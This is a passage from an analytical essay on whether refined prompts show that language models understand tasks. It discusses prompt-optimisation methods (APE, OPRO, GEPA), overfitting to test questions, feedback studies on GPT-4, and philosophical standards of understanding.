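Other revisions lead the model to perform a task that suits the problem better. On a set of arithmetic word problems, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. The added sentence makes a worked solution the likely continuation. Because it contains no arithmetic and nothing about the problems, the ability to write that solution must already be in the model's weights.

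Finally, a revision can fit the prompt to the test questions without improving it at all. Suppose that somebody tries 20 prompts on 50 questions, and that every prompt has a true accuracy of 70 percent. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of 20 will lie about 1.87 standard errors above the average, so its expected score is

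0.70 + 1.87 × 0.065 ≈ 0.82

The winning prompt appears to have gained 12 points, but on new questions it would fall back to 70 percent. With 500 questions, the best score would be only about 74 percent. The apparent gain is usually smaller in practice, because different prompts tend to fail on the same hard questions, so their scores differ less.

### The Clever Hans comparison

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to tiny movements his questioners unintentionally made when he reached the right number. If the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

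Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that when a person keeps prompting a model until it solves a problem, the credit and the blame belong to the person. In his view, the model only guesses, and the person steers it by objecting to wrong guesses and stopping at the right one. He proposes asking whether a person or a program sends the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or just tell the model to try again.

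Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, had tested this on graph colouring. The solver must give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. They gave GPT-4 100 small networks and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback:

| Feedback | Networks solved |
|---|---|
| None, with a single answer | 16% |
| GPT-4 criticises its own answers | 1% |
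| A program reports only whether the answer is right | nearly 40% |
| A program also names one error, or all of them | nearly 40% |
| None, but a program looks for a correct answer among 15 separate ones | about 40% |

Naming the errors made no significant difference, and 15 independent attempts did as well as 15 rounds of feedback. The improvement therefore seems to have come from having more attempts and a reliable judge. GPT-4 was a very poor judge. When it criticised its own answers, it produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the networks but never identified one as correct. In 39 of these cases, it reported errors that didn't exist and went on to give a wrong answer. In a separate test, it accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings.

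The comparison with Hans still gives GPT-4 too little credit. One of the published networks has 14 points, 17 connections and three colours, so there are

3¹⁴ = 4,782,969

ways to colour it. Of these, 3,456 are correct, or about 1 in 1,400, and someone who coloured it at random 15 times would succeed about 1 percent of the time. Most of the networks had more connections, which generally makes random success even less likely. GPT-4's guesses were therefore far better than chance, and a judge who only reports success or failure can't have supplied that. Hans's tapping contained nothing about the sum until somebody reacted to it.

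These results also come from the 2023 version of GPT-4. Developers have since trained reasoning models partly by rewarding correct final answers, which favours models that catch their own mistakes. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that an experimental version of its R1 model began to revisit its earlier steps during this kind of training. But a model can revisit a step and still misjudge it. Asking a reasoning model to tell correct colourings from incorrect ones would test its judgment directly.

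### Programs that refine prompts

A program can refine prompts without a person diagnosing each error. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced one such program, APE, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. A language model is given a few solved examples and generates instructions, 50 by default, that could have produced the answers. APE tries each instruction on the target model and counts the correct answers. It drops weak candidates early, tests the others on more examples and returns the highest-scoring one.

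With InstructGPT, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another. The comparison somewhat favours APE because it could test its candidates before choosing, and much of its success came from this selection. Small models wrote good instructions less often, but Zhou and colleagues still found some by generating enough candidates.

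OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, introduced, also gives the writing model a record of earlier attempts. In each round, the model sees previous instructions in order of their scores, along with a few sample problems, and writes up to eight new ones. The program scores these and adds them to the record. The table shows how Google's PaLM 2-L did on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with different instructions:

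| Instruction | Written by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way…" | APE | 58.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | People | 71.8% |
| "Break this down." | PaLM 2-L, through OPRO | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | Instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L, through OPRO | 80.2% |

The best instruction contains no more mathematics than the others, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the ranking. OPRO didn't require a prediction, because it scored the wordings and the writing model produced more like the ones that worked.

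The method in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what Sabeti did, because a model reads the failures and tries to explain them. The program runs the current prompt on a few training problems and collects the model's reasoning, answers and any written feedback, such as compiler error messages. A language model reads this material, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same problems, the program tests it on a separate validation set.

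GEPA starts each cycle from a prompt picked at random among those with the top score on at least one validation problem, favouring prompts that lead on more problems. This prevents the search from getting stuck on one early success. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best average score.

On test questions GEPA had not used, its prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2 percent. Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a training method that changes the model's weights, on the smaller Qwen3 8B. GEPA averaged 54.9 percent after about 4,000 runs, and GRPO averaged 48.9 percent after 24,000. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38 percent to GEPA's 32.

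The largest gain was on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents. One of the original prompts read "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It omitted that the query was for a second search, and that this search should find what the first one had missed. The refined prompt included both facts. It added that the missing document often covers a broader subject, so if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38 to 69 percent. A new employee given only the original prompt would have struggled too, so much of this gain probably came from supplying the missing information.

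### Odd prompts and misleading scores

Automatic searches for high-scoring prompts can find ones that no person would write. Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, had Llama 2 70B optimise its own prompt for GSM8K. The highest-scoring prompt on one set of 50 questions was a request to plot a course through turbulence and find the source of an anomaly. It also supplied the start of the answer, a captain's log entry with a stardate. They remarked that an affinity for Star Trek seemed to improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

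Battle and Gollapudi's own figures don't support this very well. With the Star Trek prompt, the model solved 33 of the 50 questions that the program had used to choose that prompt, but only 26 of 50 others. It solved 30 of those others with no system message. With the handwritten combination that they had picked from 60 as the best on the second 50 questions, the model solved 34 of those questions and 22 of the first 50. Each prompt did better on the questions used to choose it, as we would expect if the prompts were partly fitted to those questions, though samples of 50 are small. They compared the prompts by averaging the two scores, which leaves half of this advantage in the result.

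A prompt can also score well on the measure without doing what the user wants. Zhou and colleagues used APE to find instructions that made InstructGPT's answers more truthful. Some of the best-scoring instructions led it to reply "No comment", which is never false but tells the user very little. A person would notice this at once, but a program can detect it only with a second measure that rewards informative answers.

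Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for a prompt that lowered scores without changing the task. The resulting prompt mixed facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into ordinary instructions. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76 to 10 percent. In most cases the model ended its response by copying the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. The original prompt had the same placeholder and hadn't caused this problem, so the model's grasp of a simple formatting instruction depended on irrelevant trivia.

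### When the model writes the better prompt

When a model writes a better prompt for itself through APE or OPRO, that doesn't show that it understands the task. The model only has to produce varied and plausible instructions, because both methods use scores to pick out the good ones. People also supply the solved examples and decide what counts as a correct answer. In answer to Kambhampati's questions, a program sends the follow-up prompts, but people still supply the certified answers.

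GEPA provides better evidence. A model is very unlikely to have found the advice about parishes and regions by varying its wording at random. It had to connect particular failures with something missing from the prompt, as Sabeti did for GPT-3. GEPA still uses scores to filter the model's proposals, so we can't assume that every explanation the model writes is right. A model may also state a lesson but fail to apply it until the lesson appears in the prompt.

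Without reliable scores, self-refinement can go wrong. In *You Can Just Say How To Do Things*, Caulfield describes building a film analysis tool by having Claude write the prompt, criticising the results and letting Claude revise it. Claude added definitions, quality checks and loops, and the analyses got steadily worse. One analysis gave the climax of *Rocky* as the moment when Rocky says "Cut me" so that he can return to the ring. Caulfield then ran out of tokens and spent an hour and a half writing down how he analyses a film himself. This rambling text of about 3,000 words worked much better. The understanding missing from the earlier prompt was clearly Caulfield's, although this is one person's experience and he judged the results himself.

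### People need clarification too

The strongest reply to the Clever Hans comparison is that people also depend on clarification. An assistant whose manager says "sort these files" may need to ask whether to sort them by date or by client. If she sorts them well, nobody gives the manager all the credit, because she had to understand the answer and apply it to files the manager never mentioned.

The same is true of some refined prompts. Caulfield compares prompting to teaching, and a teacher's knowledge of a subject doesn't prevent the student from understanding it. His text described a method, but Claude still had to find the themes, the crisis and the climax of *Cast Away*. Even when refinement is automatic, the model needs some ability to use feedback. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports that OPRO's success depends strongly on the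 model and that smaller models have difficulty using a long history of attempts.

The model deserves more credit when the clarification leaves it more of the work. If Sabeti had put the hard drive question in the prompt with its answer, GPT-3 would only have had to copy the answer. Examples about tyres and radios left it more to do. Telling a model "wrong, try again" gives away the answer when there are only two possible replies, but in the colouring problem it rules out only one colouring among millions.

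Using clarification well also means noticing when it is mistaken, which GPT-4 did badly. Stechly and colleagues sent it more than 1,000 false complaints, each about a pair of connected points that it had coloured correctly. GPT-4 made the requested change in 94 percent of cases, the same rate as for a single genuine complaint. So it understood what each complaint asked it to change but apparently didn't check whether the complaint was true. Someone who understood the problem could have checked by comparing two colours, though people also sometimes give in to a confident examiner.

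### Telling the explanations apart

The most basic check is to test the final prompt on questions that nobody has used to choose between prompts. A gain from lucky selection will mostly disappear, while a gain from added information or a clearer task should remain. Fitting a prompt to particular problems is harmless if those are the only problems the user wants to solve. Agrawal and colleagues did this deliberately when they used GEPA to write programs for specialised chips.

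New questions of the same kind can share the prompt's accidental patterns, so close variants are a useful second check. Sabeti's piano questions, like the altered puzzles, looked like familiar questions but had different right answers. A tester can also change only the appearance. Kambhampati reports that when his group disguised the names of the actions and objects in planning problems, GPT-4's performance collapsed, although standard planning programs were unaffected by the new names. If a refined prompt works only with the original names, the refinement has not given the model a general method.

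Removing each added line in turn shows which part of a revision mattered. If GPT-3 had still answered the hard drive question without the radio example, the similarity between radios and hard drives would have been a less likely explanation. Replacing both additions with "How" questions about animals would have tested the effect of the first word more directly. Caulfield did part of this by accident, since his prompt worked before he added two sample analyses. Lines can substitute for each other, so a tester should sometimes remove several at once.

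The last check is to try the prompt on another model. Information that a task requires should help any model that can use it, but a wording that works because of one model's quirks may not. InstructGPT scored 40.7 percent on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step" and 43.0 percent with APE's "step by step way" sentence. PaLM 2-L, however, scored 13 points lower with APE's sentence than with "Let's think step by step."

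GEPA's prompts transferred much better. Those it developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, where the original prompt left out the purpose of the search. But transfer alone doesn't show that a prompt works through its ordinary meaning, because some of the garbled prompts that Melamed and colleagues found also worked on other models.

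## What would count as understanding a task

Even if a refined prompt passed all these checks, someone could still deny that the model understands the task, because the three views disagree partly about what models do and partly about what "understand" requires. For instance, Shanahan and a supporter of the task-learning view could agree about how a model completes "crick, crack" and still disagree about whether it has grasped the rule.

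People in this dispute apply at least four standards of understanding. They may require reliable performance across variations of the task, an internal model of the task that guides the answer, a grasp of the request's purpose, or meaning that comes from a connection with the world or what speakers intend.

### Reliable performance

The best argument for judging by performance is that we judge people this way. A teacher can't look inside a pupil's head, so she sets varied questions that he hasn't seen before, and if he keeps getting them right, she concludes that he understands. Anyone can test a commercial model in the same way without access to its weights.

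In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a hard case for this standard. He imagined a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table, which programmers have filled in advance with a sensible response to every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine would perform perfectly, but Block held that it would have no intelligence of its own, since the programmers had done all the thinking. Nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of just 20 tokens is

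50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). A language model can't work this way in general, but it can store answers to common questions, and altered puzzles sometimes trigger them.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new ones. Any real table would have this problem, but Block's imagined table has no gaps. If Block's table lacks understanding, the reason must be how it produces its replies, so anyone who agrees with Block has to accept that understanding depends on more than performance. Performance can still be very good evidence of understanding, because a system of limited size is unlikely to succeed on enough new cases by looking up the answers.

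### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher can rely on a short exam because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, so it could pass the exam without understanding the concept.

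They use the word "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. Let f(x) be 1 if a model treats x as a valid use of the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding, a term that refers to fake villages, if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, but f ≠ f*

The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, their failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, gave a correct explanation of the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it classified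 the word as not rhyming.

The 0.55 is double the models' actual error rate for recognising examples, which was about 27.5 percent. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on LessWrong, complains that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. But the post halves all three figures, whereas the researchers say they doubled only the one for recognising examples. The models therefore did fail at producing and editing examples about 40 percent of the time.

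The post's other objections are stronger. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the researchers didn't measure how often people fail these tasks after giving a correct definition. They only give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some of the material is also debatable, such as 40 posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting", which experts labelled for psychological biases. Still, the critic doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

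Another of their tests avoids the problem of human scores by comparing each model with itself. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 1 means guessing, inconsistency averaged 0.22, with GPT-4o at 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini at 0.03. All these models are now old, but *PotARCin* (2026) found a similar problem that memorised textbook definitions can't explain, because the models had just worked out the rules from a few examples. The models wrote each rule as a program, and even when the program was correct, they frequently contradicted it in their other answers.

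### Competence and performance

A child who can subtract may answer the question "What is the difference between 9 and 4?" by saying that 9 is bigger, because she takes "difference" in its everyday sense. Psychologists would say that she has the competence but performed poorly. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

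Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often look for reasons to discount a model's successes but rarely for reasons to excuse its failures. They call this anthropocentric bias and describe two forms. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something else may have caused it. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model isn't really competent if it solves a problem differently from people, even if its method is general.

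In sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", "holds" has to agree with "man". An early study found that people did better than language models on such sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. As Lappin (2026) recounts in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Andrew Lampinen later gave models two examples first, and even the smaller of his two models did at least as well as people. He also used larger models than the earlier study, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which critics expect near-perfect accuracy from models but ignore people's mistakes.

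The ability we are testing determines which obstacles we should excuse. A child who can subtract may get a subtraction question wrong because she misunderstands its wording. Her mistake doesn't show that she can't subtract, but it does show that she didn't understand the question. Disputes about prompts are often about this ability to work out what somebody is asking. A model that needs a specially framed prompt may therefore be competent at the task but poor at recognising a request for it.

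Different tests of the same competence can also disagree. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether 17 models knew which word to stress. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. For each of 282 such pairs, one method counted a model as correct if

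log P(good sentence | context) > log P(bad sentence | context)

The other main method showed the model both sentences and asked which was better.

All the models beat chance when Pasternak compared probabilities. The smaller ones did worse when he asked them to choose, but some larger models did much better, and Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3 percent with one prompt. Pasternak argues that the probabilities are a noisy measure because models rarely stress words unless asked to. Consistent with this, replacing the capitals and other usual markers with random symbols generally harmed the probability results more than the choices.

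He suggests that the two methods may test different abilities, loosely comparable to producing and comprehending language, though he admits that these terms are anthropomorphic. If he is right, a model can pass one test and fail the other without either result being wrong, and it may be pointless to ask which test measures the model's real competence.

### An internal model of the task

If performance alone isn't enough, the natural next step is to require the right kind of process inside the system. This standard excludes Block's table and explains why a system that meets it can handle new cases. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) defend a graded version in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it.

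At the conceptual level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model claimed to be the bridge. The lexical task heads also seem to be evidence for this level, because they signal "opposite" whether the prompt uses instructions or examples.

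The next level is a grasp of the current state of the world, or a small part of it. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. It still produced legal moves in lines of play excluded from its training. The researchers could read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and when they changed the internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

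At the highest level, a model grasps a principle that unifies many facts. The main example is a small model that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, so that

55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13

At first the model memorised the sums it was shown and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the new ones right. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles, so that turning 55 steps around a circle and then 71 more ends at the same point as turning 13. Few people add this way, but Millière and Rathkopf would say this is no reason to deny that the model can add.

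It is hard to say whether a model understands a task when it has the right mechanism but doesn't reliably use it. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text to general procedures, which run in parallel and can overwhelm each other. In one model, researchers found a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such a model doesn't deserve the trust we give to people, who can override their shortcuts. Millière and Rathkopf think the same kind of interference hides a competence the model has. They agree with Beckmann and Queloz about the mechanism but disagree about whether understanding requires control over it.

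A motley mix of mechanisms could also produce potemkin understanding, if one mechanism supplies the definition and a worse one applies it, so the two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. But we can't infer from Othello-GPT that a large model has a sound internal model of haikus, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't look inside the models they tested.

### The purpose behind a request

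Requests leave a lot unsaid. An assistant that understands a request's purpose can often fill in what is missing and notice when a literal answer would be useless. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash presumably wants a clean car, so they need to drive it there.

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, shows how someone can follow instructions without this grasp. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in Chinese questions, and he matches the symbols to the rules and copies out other symbols, which form excellent answers in Chinese. He understands the rulebook's instructions but may not even know that he is answering questions.

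However, people can understand a task without knowing what it is for. A clerk told to sort forms by date understands the task even if nobody has explained why the dates matter. Requiring people to understand every further purpose would exclude much ordinary work. A more reasonable standard would require them to understand only as much of the purpose as they need to do the task properly, which is very little for sorting forms and more for giving advice about a car wash.

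### Meaning, the world and other people

Searle argued that the man could follow the rules forever without learning what any Chinese word meant, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. Bender and Koller reach a similar conclusion by arguing that text alone doesn't show how words relate to anything outside language. The best defence of requiring a grasp of meaning is that words are normally about something. A person who could discuss bread fluently but had no idea that it was food would be missing the most important fact about it.

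The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system of man, rulebook and records, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the memorised system would understand something that the man doesn't. Both sides are relying on intuition, and better evidence about language models is unlikely to settle the dispute. The room also differs from Block's table, because Searle's rulebook could contain a detailed internal model of whatever the questions are about.

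Beckmann and Queloz report one argument that models can meet part of this standard. On some theories, an internal state is about a bridge if it has the function of representing the bridge, and it can acquire that function through a history of selection. Training selects internal states that help the model predict text, so those states might acquire such functions. A sceptic could reply that the state's function is only to predict the word "bridge".

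Tasks that hardly concern the world, such as reversing a list of invented words, are a hard case for this standard. Communicative intent isn't always necessary either. A pupil can understand a randomly generated addition exercise even though nobody had that sum in mind. The standard seems right for a request to describe a bridge but too strict for a request to reverse "crick, crack".

### Two arguments from framing

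The four standards help to test two common arguments. The sceptical one goes like this:

1. The model's answers change when somebody changes the framing.
2. Anything that understands a task gives the same answers however somebody frames it.
3. Therefore, the model doesn't understand the task.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises have problems. Premise 1 is relevant only if the task stayed the same, and Cammarata's prompt changed it. Premise 2 is false of people, as the disease problem shows. A weaker, more plausible premise is that the more a system's answers depend on features unrelated to the task, the less it understands the task. But that premise makes the conclusion a matter of degree.

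The optimistic argument has the same structure:

1. With the right prompt, the model gives the right answers.
2. Only something that understands the task could give those answers.
3. Therefore, the model understands the task.

Block's table is a counterexample to premise 2. In more ordinary counterexamples, the prompt contains the answer, or somebody tried so many prompts that one succeeded by luck. The premise is more plausible when the questions are new and varied and the prompt doesn't reveal the answers. Even then, it applies only to the model with that prompt, and doesn't show that the model understood the request when somebody worded it differently.

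### Creating understanding and revealing it

When a new prompt works, it may have revealed an ability the model already had or given the model something it lacked. "Let's think step by step" is the clearest example of the first. At the other extreme, a model can't know the laws of a fictional country until somebody puts them in the prompt. If it then applies them correctly to new cases, the prompt has created an understanding of those laws, at least until the conversation ends.

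One way to test whether a prompt draws on an ability the model already had or adds something new is to replace it with a prompt that contains no information about how to do the task. If the model still succeeds, it already had the ability. If it succeeds only when the prompt supplies the rule, and its answers change correctly when the rule changes, the prompt added something new. A prompt that works only on the questions used to choose it has neither drawn on an existing ability nor added a new one.

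*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines this question for reasoning about other people's minds. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified what a character knew or believed 99.4 percent of the time, but was right only 27.5 percent of the time when it had to use such information to predict or judge behaviour. According to the paper, interventions such as asking for step-by-step reasoning can partly close this kind of gap. The model probably already had any ability that such a general request brings out, but the remaining gap may reflect either a missing ability or one that nobody has yet found the right prompt for.

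Step-by-step reasoning also complicates the distinction. Millière and Rathkopf compare it to giving a student pen and paper, which reveals a competence that mental arithmetic had hidden. But they cite theoretical work showing that models of this kind can't solve many sequential problems if they have to answer immediately. The model can solve those problems only by writing out intermediate steps, so the prompt does more than reveal an existing ability. Whether we say the student could already do the sum depends on whether we count the paper as part of her ability.

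A single prompt can both reveal an ability the model already has and give it information it lacks. Cammarata's prelude showed that GPT-3 could tell some nonsense from sense, which it must have learned in training. The prelude also specified that a nonsense question should get the reply "yo be real", a rule for that conversation that GPT-3 could not have learned in training.
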